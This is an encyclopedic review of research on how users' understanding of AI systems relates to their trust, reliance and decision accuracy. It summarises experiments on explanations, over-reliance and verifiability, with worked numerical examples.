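# How users' understanding of an AI system relates to reliance, trust and task performance

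## What understanding, trust, reliance and performance mean

People use AI systems for recommendations, answers, text and program code, but few could say how the systems produce them. Researchers in psychology, engineering and human-computer interaction study whether people who understand a system better also trust it more sensibly, follow it at the right moments and get better results. The question arose with autopilots and automated factory controllers, then with models that recommend a diagnosis or a loan decision, and again with chatbots and programming assistants.

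A common assumption is that explanations lead to better results by helping users understand the system. In this view, understanding leads to calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how often the system is right. Calibrated trust then leads to appropriate reliance, meaning that the user follows correct advice and rejects wrong advice, which improves results. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) describes a shorter version as widespread: transparency improves decisions because it enables users to detect and correct the AI's errors.

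Understanding, trust, reliance and performance don't always improve together. A user may read an explanation of a system without understanding the system any better. Someone who knows exactly how it works may still misjudge how often it is wrong, and someone who knows that it is right four times in five may not know which answers to reject. A user may also separate good advice from bad correctly but take so long that doing the job alone would have been quicker. Yet a person who always follows a system that is better at the task than they are will usually do better than they would alone, even without understanding it.

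The European Union has nevertheless written part of the assumption into law. *Article 14* of the AI Act, on human oversight, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand a system's capacities and limitations and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically. The duty does not apply yet. It takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). One legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the focus on providers does too little to address design and context as causes of the bias.

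### Explanations

In this field, an explanation is any information that a designer includes with an output to tell the user why the system produced it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a text classifier. For about half of the participants, the screen also highlighted the words that most influenced each prediction. This is a feature-based explanation, one of the most common kinds in experiments. For the same task, a designer could show similar reviews already known to be genuine or fake (an example-based explanation), state an if-then rule, or show what change to the review would have reversed the prediction (a counterfactual). Jakubik and colleagues used predicted outcomes as explanations, showing participants who were deciding on loan applications the expected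 return from lending and from refusing. Language models can also generate explanations in ordinary sentences. Some display a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model generates before its answer, in full or as a summary.

Explanations also differ in scope, with local explanations covering a single case and global ones covering the model as a whole. The highlighted words in the hotel experiment were local. The feature-based explanations in the loan experiment were global. They showed the overall weight of income, credit score and other features in the model, which tells a user which features affect the model's predictions but very little about whether it has misjudged a particular applicant. Two experiments that report on "feature-based explanations" can therefore have shown people quite different things.

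*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, also points out that an explanation can be wrong when the advice is right, or right when the advice is wrong. A user who judges advice by the quality of its explanation will misjudge it in both cases.

### Understanding the system and understanding the work

Understanding an AI system can mean being able to describe how it works, predict what it will output, or tell where it will fail, and a person can have one of these abilities without the others. The hotel-review classifier was a support vector machine, an older type of model that, roughly, sorted the reviews by weighing the words in them. A participant could know this without being able to predict how it would classify a particular review. Another might notice that it tends to label gushing reviews fake, and so predict its output quite well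 without knowing how it works. Neither would necessarily know which reviews it gets wrong.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) describes human understanding using three concepts. The task decision boundary separates cases whose right answer is yes from those whose right answer is no. The model decision boundary separates cases where the model answers yes from those where it answers no. Model error occurs in the cases that fall between the two boundaries. The paper organises 32 experimental papers around these concepts and reports no quantitative behavioural measure of human understanding that falls outside them. The concepts do not include the ability to describe the model's mechanism, which researchers have to assess by asking people about it because it has no direct counterpart in how people classify cases.

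Knowledge of the task boundary means understanding the task or the product itself, rather than the AI. A programmer may know in detail how language models generate text but be unable to follow the code that one has just written, while a colleague who could not explain what a language model is may read the same code and spot the bug. Because the word "understanding" covers both kinds of knowledge, people often use studies of one as evidence for claims about the other.

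The difference between predicting an AI's output and predicting its errors matters for reliance because users normally see the AI's answer before deciding whether to accept it. Users who know the right answer can tell whether the AI is wrong without understanding the system, but those who cannot judge the answer directly need to know where the system tends to fail. Being able to predict the output adds little at that point unless it helps them work out where the errors are.

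Psychologists call a person's internal picture of a system a mental model. A functional mental model covers how to use the system, such as what to type, what output to expect and which requests it handles badly. A structural mental model also covers how the system works inside. For example, most drivers have a functional model of a gearbox, while mechanics have a structural one. It is an open question which kind an AI user needs.

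Researchers measure understanding of the system in several ways. The easiest is to ask people how well they think they understand it, but this measures only their impression. A quiz tests whether they can state facts about the mechanism. In forward simulation, participants see an input and predict the system's output. A variant asks them to predict whether the system will be right, which is closest to what a user must judge in practice. Later experiments show that good scores on these measures often fail to predict good decisions.

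### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

The standard account of trust in machines comes from research on automation. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour that follows. Earlier writers had called trust an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the vulnerable state itself. Lee and See relate these definitions using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Because circumstances often do not allow it, they write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. An operator may trust a controller and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging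 it takes more effort than it saves.

Not every paper defines trust this way. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, which is an intention in Lee and See's scheme. But it too distinguishes trust from acting on advice, and it notes that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but still judges the adviser's recommendation to be the best option. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affect the decision.

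Lee and See describe failures caused by relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches a system's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is called overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is called distrust.

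Trust that is well calibrated on average is of limited use to a user, though. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and its mistakes follow no pattern that anyone could spot. A user who knows this figure, and therefore accepts 80% of the answers without being able to tell which are right, can expect 68 correct decisions in 100: 64 from accepting right answers and 4 from rejecting wrong ones. Accepting every answer would have given 80. Lee and See have two terms for what this user lacks. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity is whether it attaches to particular functions and moments or only to the system as a whole. Neither helps if the errors are random. Schemmer and colleagues observe that the best policy in that case is always to follow the AI if it is better than the person on average, and never to follow it if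 it is worse. Case-by-case judgement helps only where some errors are systematic enough for a person to recognise.

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which trust can rest: performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it operates) and purpose (why its designers built it). An explanation supplies process information, and a track record supplies performance information. Operators tend to trust a system when they can understand its algorithms and it seems capable of meeting their goals. But Lee and See also argue that trust guides reliance most when a system is too complex for a complete understanding to be practical. On that view, trust partly substitutes for understanding, so more of one may not bring more of the other.

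Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Schemmer and colleagues used four statements, each rated on a seven-point scale, including "I think I can trust the AI" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind". These two statements are about different things, and someone might reasonably agree with only one of them. A rating of 5 on such a scale also can't be compared directly with a system's accuracy of 80%. To judge whether trust is calibrated, researchers need a measure that can be compared with accuracy, such as the user's own estimate of how often the AI is right.

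Questionnaire answers are somewhat related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a scale of trust and intention to believe the AI correlated moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = .425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI, while those who made more use of its explanations reported relying on it more. A low trust score may therefore come from a person who is checking carefully, so it does not necessarily indicate a failure of the system.

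### How much people rely, and how well

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the user's final answer matches the AI's. It measures the amount of reliance but not its quality. For example, two users, Anna and Ben, work with an AI that answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers accepted | 72 | 79 |
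| Wrong AI answers accepted | 14 | 7 |
| Total agreement with the AI | 86 | 86 |
| Right AI answers rejected | 8 | 1 |
| Wrong AI answers rejected | 6 | 13 |
| Correct final answers | 78 | 92 |

Each question has only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong one means giving the right one. A user's score is therefore the AI's right answers they accept plus the wrong answers they reject. Anna and Ben agree with the AI equally often, but Anna would have done slightly better by accepting every answer, while Ben scores 12 points higher than the AI.

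Schoeffer and colleagues calculate how widely such scores can vary. A user who agrees 86 times with this AI rejects 14 answers. The user ends with 94 correct answers if all 14 were wrong, and 66 if all 14 were right. A user who rejects 14 at random can expect about 72. So Anna has some ability to tell right advice from wrong, though not enough for her rejections to improve the result. The same framework shows that a user who agrees with this AI in fewer than 60 cases cannot match its accuracy, however well they choose what to reject.

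The table doesn't show what Anna and Ben would have answered alone. When Anna accepts a right answer, the AI may have changed her mind or confirmed what she already thought. Many experiments therefore use a sequential design, in which participants answer, see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer. Researchers can then calculate the switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the participant moves to the AI's answer. But like agreement, the switch rate doesn't distinguish between following right advice and following wrong advice.

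Schemmer and colleagues instead measure reliance with two ratios. Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right, and is the share in which the person switched to the right answer. Relative self-reliance covers cases in which the person was first right and the AI was wrong, and is the share in which the person kept the right answer. Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user scores 1 on each. The ratios exclude cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell from them whether the person relied on the AI.

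The two ratios need to be interpreted together. In the hotel-review experiment, on a set of reviews chosen so that the AI was right on half, participants without explanations had a relative AI reliance of 30% and a relative self-reliance of 72%. Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% as a sign that people were highly able to recognise wrong advice. But the 30% means that the same group also kept its own answer in 70% of the cases where that answer was wrong and the advice was right. Participants kept their answers about equally often whether or not they should have, which looks more like stubbornness than an ability to tell right advice from wrong.

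The ratios can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The margins of error were wide in both comparisons. A single score would have shown almost no effect, because the benefit and the harm would have nearly cancelled out.

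An average score can also overstate how well people rely on an AI. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding natural-language explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on following the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so there was no sign that participants had become better at telling the two apart. Following an AI somewhat more often, whether or not its advice is right, raises such a score whenever the AI is right more often than not.

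Schoeffer and colleagues note that the sequential design does not match many real settings, where people see the AI's recommendation before they have formed any view, and that people who must commit to a first answer may cling to it. They instead study the concurrent design, in which the task and advice appear together. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential or multi-step procedure, so most of what the field knows about appropriate reliance comes from people who had already made an initial decision.

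Researchers define over-reliance in different ways. In the broad sense, it means following wrong advice, while under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Schemmer and colleagues count over-reliance only when the person first had the right answer and then gave it up. If a user and an AI both judge a fake review to be genuine, the user over-relies under the broad definition but not under this narrower one. Schoeffer and colleagues compare totals instead, so a person over-relies if they agree with an AI more often than it is right. Anna and Ben both over-rely in this sense, because they each agree with the AI 86 times and it is right 80 times, but this does not hurt Ben's performance.

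### Performance

Performance usually means final accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct after the person has seen the advice. In Raees and Papangelis's review, it was the most common objective measure, reported in 16 of the 22 studies. A person with an AI may do better than the same person alone but worse than the AI alone, so whether a result is good depends on the comparison. Human-AI synergy is a stricter standard that requires the person and AI together to outperform whichever does better alone. Ben meets it if he would score below 92 unaided. Schemmer and colleagues include synergy in their definition of appropriate reliance, but participants in their experiment did not achieve it.

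Accuracy doesn't measure how long a decision takes or how well the person does the task once the AI is removed. This unaided performance may matter more to a student or a trainee doctor than their accuracy with the AI. A person's accuracy can improve with the AI while their unaided performance gets worse. For unaided performance, the person's understanding of the work is a more obvious thing to examine than their understanding of the AI.

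Most of these measures come from tasks with a fixed right answer, where the user either accepts or rejects the AI's answer. When there are more than two options, rejecting a wrong answer doesn't tell the user which one is right. When a chatbot writes an essay or a programming assistant writes code, there may be no single right answer, and the user can keep some parts, rewrite others and discard the rest. Raees and Papangelis list reliance on such output among the things research has barely begun to measure.

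## Theories of how understanding could change reliance

An explanation can change what a user does without improving their understanding of the system. It may make wrong answers easier to spot, make checking quicker, or just make the system look competent. Researchers have built theories around each of these effects, and the theories differ on when explanations should help.

### When checking pays

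A made-up example makes the theories easier to compare. An AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability p, so a user who accepts every answer is also right with probability p. Another user checks each answer, catches a share d of the AI's errors and wrongly overturns a share f of its right answers. With only two possible answers, checking changes accuracy by

(1 − p)d − pf

Suppose the user catches 60% of errors (d = 0.6) and overturns 5% of right answers (f = 0.05). If the AI is right 80% of the time, the user corrects 12% of all answers and spoils 4%, so accuracy rises from 80% to 88%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the user corrects 3% and spoils 4.75%, so accuracy falls from 95% to 93.25%, even though the user checks just as skilfully. Checking has no net effect on accuracy when the AI's own accuracy is p = d/(d + f), or about 92%.

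Anna and Ben from the previous section fit the same formula, with d = 0.3 and f = 0.1 for Anna and d = 0.65 and f = 0.0125 for Ben.

One way to check the AI's answer is to redo the whole task. If a user is right with probability a regardless of what the AI answers, and always keeps their own answer, the formula reduces to a − p. A user who is less accurate than the AI therefore does worse by checking this way, and needs another way to find its errors.

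An explanation might help by raising d (the share of the AI's wrong answers that users correct), lowering f (the share of its right answers that users wrongly change) or reducing the effort of checking. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, d is 0.6 and f is 0.05. Raising d to 0.8 still leaves users slightly less accurate than if they had accepted every answer, while lowering f to 0.01 instead makes them about two percentage points more accurate. The more accurate the AI is, the more important it is that users don't reject its right answers.

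But an explanation might do none of this and only raise the user's estimate of p. A user who comes to believe that an AI with 80% accuracy is right 95% of the time will stop checking its answers and lose the eight points. If the AI really is right 95% of the time, the same belief helps, because checking was making the user's results worse. Such an explanation can therefore improve results with a very accurate AI and worsen them with a less accurate one.

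### Weighing effort against gain

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) describes over-reliance as a choice. A user can either engage with the task, by solving it alone or verifying the AI's answer, or rely on the AI. People weigh what each strategy requires, such as effort and time, against its benefits, such as pay or avoiding an embarrassing mistake. They may do this unconsciously, and they lean towards the strategy that seems worth more to them. Many researchers have instead blamed cognitive bias, saying that people anchor on the AI's answer or treat the mere presence of an explanation as a reason to trust it.

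In the made-up example, a user of this kind checks when the gain in accuracy times the value of a right answer is greater than the effort of checking. If a right answer is worth 50 cents, checking the 80% AI earns the user four cents a question. If it is worth one cent, checking earns less than a tenth of a cent, and few people would bother.

The model could also explain why explanations had so often failed to reduce over-reliance. In one earlier experiment, participants answered reading-comprehension questions, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage, so the explanation did not save them effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore predicted that explanations would help most when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to check.

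They tested this with mazes. Participants had to pick the real exit out of four, with a suggestion from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time. In some conditions the screen also highlighted a path to the suggested exit, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path ran through a wall. Easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. Participants first practised with feedback, then worked without it. Over-reliance was the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

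| Experiment | New participants | What varied | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Suggestion alone or with highlighted path | Reduction with path: easy 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17), medium 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08), hard 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| 2 | 170 | Path highlighted or written out in words | Reduction with highlighting: medium 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78), hard 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| 3 | 31 | How obvious the path made the error, hard mazes only | No over-reliance when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
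| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 or 50 cents per correct hard maze | Reduction with higher bonus: 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |
| 5 | 76 | Pay that people would give up for an explanation | Medium over easy mazes: 17 credits (5 to 29); highlighted over written path: 19 credits (10 to 28) |

The reductions in over-reliance are estimates from a statistical model in which zero means no difference, not percentage points. Experiments 2 and 3 reused participants from earlier experiments for comparison. In the fifth experiment, participants chose repeatedly between a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for 100 credits, and a maze that also had an explanation, for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower amount until it neared the point where the participant would have no preference between the two.

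Most of the predictions held. The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in hard mazes but made no measurable difference in easy ones, where anyone could find the exit. An exploratory analysis found that it also improved accuracy in hard mazes. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did no better than the suggestion alone. In the fourth experiment, highlighting again reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, by 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36). This replication matters because participants in the first three experiments earned a flat $4 and had no financial reason to be accurate.

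The results for the medium mazes fit the theory less well. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted a reduction there but did not find a clear one. They suggest the mazes may not have been hard enough, yet participants in the fifth experiment gave up more pay for explanations in medium mazes than in easy ones. Unless researchers measure effort independently, they can always explain a failed prediction by supposing that the explanation saved too little effort. The result for the blue path comes from only 15 people.

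It would count against this theory if over-reliance stayed the same when checking became demonstrably easier or the stakes rose. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* reports something close to this. In that study, example-based explanations were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, but they also seemed to make the model's predictions more interpretable. A defender of the theory could reply that the explanations were easy to understand but did not help people check the answer.

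### Whether the user can verify the answer

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation produces human-AI synergy only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. They compare the tasks suited to such explanations to a class of problems in computer science that are slow to solve but quick to check. For example, finding a path through a large maze takes a long search, but checking a path that someone else has drawn takes seconds.

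Whether an explanation lets users check an AI's answer depends as much on the task as on the explanation's format. If an AI answers "Ulm" when asked where Albert Einstein was born and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the user only has to read that sentence to confirm the answer. If an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that influenced the classification, the user still has to read the whole review, because a damning conclusion may come right after the highlighted praise.

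Fok and Weld argue that feature-based explanations rarely expose errors, because the quality of an explanation is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. A user who rejects a right answer because its explanation looks silly raises f in the formula. A user who correctly spots bad reasoning must still solve the problem from scratch. Checking can also work in only one direction. For example, if a drawn path through a maze crosses a wall, the user learns that this path is invalid but still doesn't know whether the maze has an exit.

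In support, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They classified five as having explanations that allowed verification, and all five showed synergy. Of the other 24, only three showed synergy, and in those three, participants who saw just the AI's advice and its confidence achieved it too. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted studies whose results were already known, and judging whether an explanation "enables verification" leaves some room for interpretation. Researchers could test the idea better by rating the explanations before running the experiments.

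On this account, users need to understand the work, and understanding the AI matters much less than designers usually assume. Someone solving a maze with an AI's help needs to know what a wall is, but not how the AI works. Fok and Weld even say that, for a single decision, an explanation that misdescribes the AI's reasoning can be good enough if it lets the user check the answer, while a faithful list of a large model's numerical weights cannot. They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn a system's capabilities over time or help developers debug it.

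The theory predicts that explanations will help little when nobody can verify the answer at the time of the decision. For example, no explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend can show that the prediction is true. It would count against the theory if explanations helped people do better on such a task than either they or the AI did alone, and by a wider margin than with only the AI's advice and confidence scores.

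### Explanations as a sign of competence

People may also respond to being given a reason, whatever the reason is. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed to a request with no reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information, 93% agreed.

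*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same effect in software. Thirty people used a mock nutrition app to plan meals on behalf of their mother. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones and ten saw placebic ones, which had the form of an explanation but no content. One placebic explanation was that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

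Eiband and colleagues compared people who saw real explanations of an app's recommendations, people who saw placebic (empty) explanations, and people who saw none. All ten people in the real-explanation group and nine of the ten in the placebic group agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with two of the ten without explanations. Eight people in the placebic group felt that they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with six in the real-explanation group. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, four people in each of these two groups chose it, and nobody without an explanation did. With only ten people per group, all with a background in information technology, the researchers drew no statistical conclusions. They suggested that experiments should compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none, which is a good suggestion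 because otherwise nobody can tell whether the content of the explanations made the difference.

One reason people may overvalue an explanation is the illusion of explanatory depth. As *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil found that people think they know how zippers and bicycles work until asked to explain the mechanism in detail. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that people similarly rated their own understanding consistently lower after researchers asked them to apply what they had learned from a model's explanations.

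The illusion may be strongest for the explanations that people like best. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants found explanations easiest to understand when they grasped what was stated but had a poor grasp of what was left out. Users in that position have no particular reason to keep checking.

Language may add to this effect. People tend to treat the ease of taking in information, which psychologists call processing fluency, as a sign that the information is true. *Irresponsible Counselors* argues that a language model's smooth prose and confident tone make an issue feel settled, so users are less likely to look for confirmation elsewhere. The essay does not test this claim. The maze experiments suggest that the influence of fluency has limits, since easy-to-read highlighted paths reduced over-reliance, presumably because they also made the errors easy to see.

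If explanations work as a sign of competence, users should follow both right and wrong advice more often. Random explanations should also have some of the same effect as real ones, and there is evidence that they do. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Compared with showing the AI's verdict alone, highlighting the words that influenced the verdict improved accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13). Highlighting random words improved it by 7 points (3 to 10). Another reanalysis, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* by Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), found that participants also accepted the advice more often with random highlights than with none. The AI was far better at the task than the participants, so following its advice more often improved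 their results even when the highlights were meaningless.

Explanations do not always raise trust. Trust scores rose with all three explanation formats tested in *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025). But in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), full explanations lowered trust compared with no explanation, possibly because they were too long or complex. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised self-reported trust, and they lowered it for the most accurate classifier. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found that people given plausible but made-up explanations of predictions about the Eurovision Song Contest were less likely to follow the AI than people given no explanation.

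These results rule out the simple version of the theory, in which any explanation raises trust. A more plausible version is that people judge the system by how sensible its explanations look, which can raise or lower their belief in p. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans, regardless of the accuracy they had observed while using it. This version would lose support if people accepted the same answers equally often whether the explanations looked sensible or not, or if they accepted wrong advice less often but correct advice just as often.

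### What an ideal user could gain

The two reanalyses by Guo and co-authors use statistical decision theory to compare participants with a rational user who makes the best possible use of the same information. Guo, Wu and colleagues' baseline is the score from the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following the person's own judgement. Their benchmark is the score of a rational user who sees the case and both answers and picks the answer more likely to be right. The gap between baseline and benchmark is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case.

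Real participants fall short of the benchmark in two ways. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. In one experiment with questions from a law school admission test, explanations did not help, and the original researchers suspected over-reliance was the reason. Guo, Wu and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI too often, but that this accounted for very little of the loss. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would have helped little. Their main benchmark is an upper limit estimated from the experiment's own data, so some of this loss may be impossible to recover, though a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

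In the hotel-review experiment, the AI performed so much better than the participants that even a rational user would have gained little by combining its judgments with their own. The lack of synergy is therefore almost no evidence about the quality of the explanations.

This approach also changes what counts as a mistake. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the user's strategy, and consider reliance appropriate if the user follows the AI when it can be expected to do better than the user would. They describe two loan applications with identical details and identical AI advice, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the usual definition of appropriate reliance, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though no one could have told the two apart.

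Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that an explanation computed from an AI's inputs and output adds no value for an ideal user who has both, because that user would already have extracted everything useful from them. If explanations help people, it must be because people are not ideal. They may misread the case, for example, and find the explanation easier to use than the raw details. The proof applies only to explanations that contain no new information, so it does not cover a chatbot's link to a document that the user had never seen.

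The same paper disputes the verifiability argument. Telling users that a model has low accuracy does not verify any answer, but it can still help by leading them to rely on their own knowledge. Fok and Weld accept that past accuracy can be a sound reason to defer to an AI or to ignore it, but point out that doing either in every case can never beat the better of the person and the AI working alone. The disagreement is therefore only about whether information that verifies nothing can improve people's judgement of individual cases.

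A standard of this kind describes what people could achieve, not what they will do, so human error cannot refute it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman calculate that explanations in an earlier experiment on product reviews offered almost no useful information beyond what participants' own judgements already contained, which would explain why accuracy hardly changed. They made this calculation after the results were known. If researchers made it in advance and it failed to predict which explanations help, there would be little reason to use it. If participants beat the benchmark, they must have had information that the researchers left out of the calculation.

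By this standard, much of the evidence also has a weakness. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Of these, 39 set tasks with a right answer and drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, such as over-reliance. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants, in at least one condition, enough information to work out the best decision.

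Hullman and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary experiment on booking flights. Participants learn that an AI predicts delays with 80% accuracy and see its confidence in each prediction, but nobody tells them how often flights are late. The confidence score does not take into account whether the AI has predicted a delay, so even a rational participant could not work out how likely a delay is. If participants follow wrong advice more often when they see explanations, the researchers can report that effect, but they cannot conclude that the participants reasoned badly.

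Flat pay can also make it hard to tell why participants rely on an AI. At least 14 of the 39 studies paid participants a flat rate, so accuracy earned them nothing extra. A participant who accepts every answer in such a study may be overestimating the AI, or may have decided that checking isn't worth the effort.

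## Experiments that explain a predictive model's advice

In most experiments on AI explanations, all participants get the same advice from the same prediction model, and a randomly chosen group also sees an explanation. If the groups then decide differently, seeing the explanation is the likely cause.

By 2020, several experiments of this kind had reported that explanations made people's decisions more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, argued that this was weaker evidence than it seemed. They listed eight earlier studies, and in every one the AI alone did better than people working with it. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When an AI is that much more accurate than people, even random highlights can improve results by making people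 agree with it more often.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same problem more severely. It included only cases in which the advice was correct, so agreeing with it more often could only raise participants' accuracy.

### Predicting the model and correcting its mistakes

If understanding a model helps people use it, the benefit should be easiest to see with a model simple enough to understand completely. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, looked for this benefit in four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and adds up the results. Some participants saw these amounts, such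 as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions almost always gave the same prediction.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned their real prices. For each of 12 new apartments, those with a model then guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who could see how the two-feature model worked were best at guessing their model's predictions, so by the standard of forward simulation they understood it best. But they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its workings hidden. Following it more closely would have helped them, because on ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than they were.

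The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a large error. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the model's workings corrected this price less than people who could not. For the other apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups' corrections did not differ measurably in size.

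The screen showed participants everything they needed to explain the error. The researchers had used the bathroom figure shown there to design the unusual apartments, but they were looking for a weakness, while participants, who received a flat $2.50, were trying to estimate a price.

The later experiments suggest that seeing the model's workings distracted people. The second, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to ordinary American levels, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and seeing its workings did no measurable harm. The fourth, with 800 people, used two apartments with three bathrooms and one bedroom, and half of the participants saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination. People who could see the model's workings again corrected it less, but only when they did not get the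 message. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra figures overloaded people, who then overlooked what was odd about the apartments. They did not measure attention directly, but the effect of the message fits this explanation.

Participants who saw both the message and the model's workings did no measurably better than those who saw only the message. Those who saw both could have worked out roughly how much to subtract from the model's prediction, because they could see what the model added for each bathroom and had just read that the number of bathrooms was unusual.

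Forward simulation may also be a poor guide to decisions because it makes people study the AI, whereas people making a decision can ignore the explanation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two situations using the same 24 pictures of meals. In the simulation task, 183 people saw how much fat each meal contained and predicted whether a simulated AI would judge the fat content to be above a given level. In the decision task, another 102 people made that judgement themselves, most of them with the AI's advice.

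The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanation was either a set of four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Either could reveal a mistake. When the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, for example, a participant could see that the "similar" meals looked wrong. Everyone who received explanations saw both kinds, one in each half of the session.

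| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation task: AI's answers predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Simulation task: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Decision task: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |

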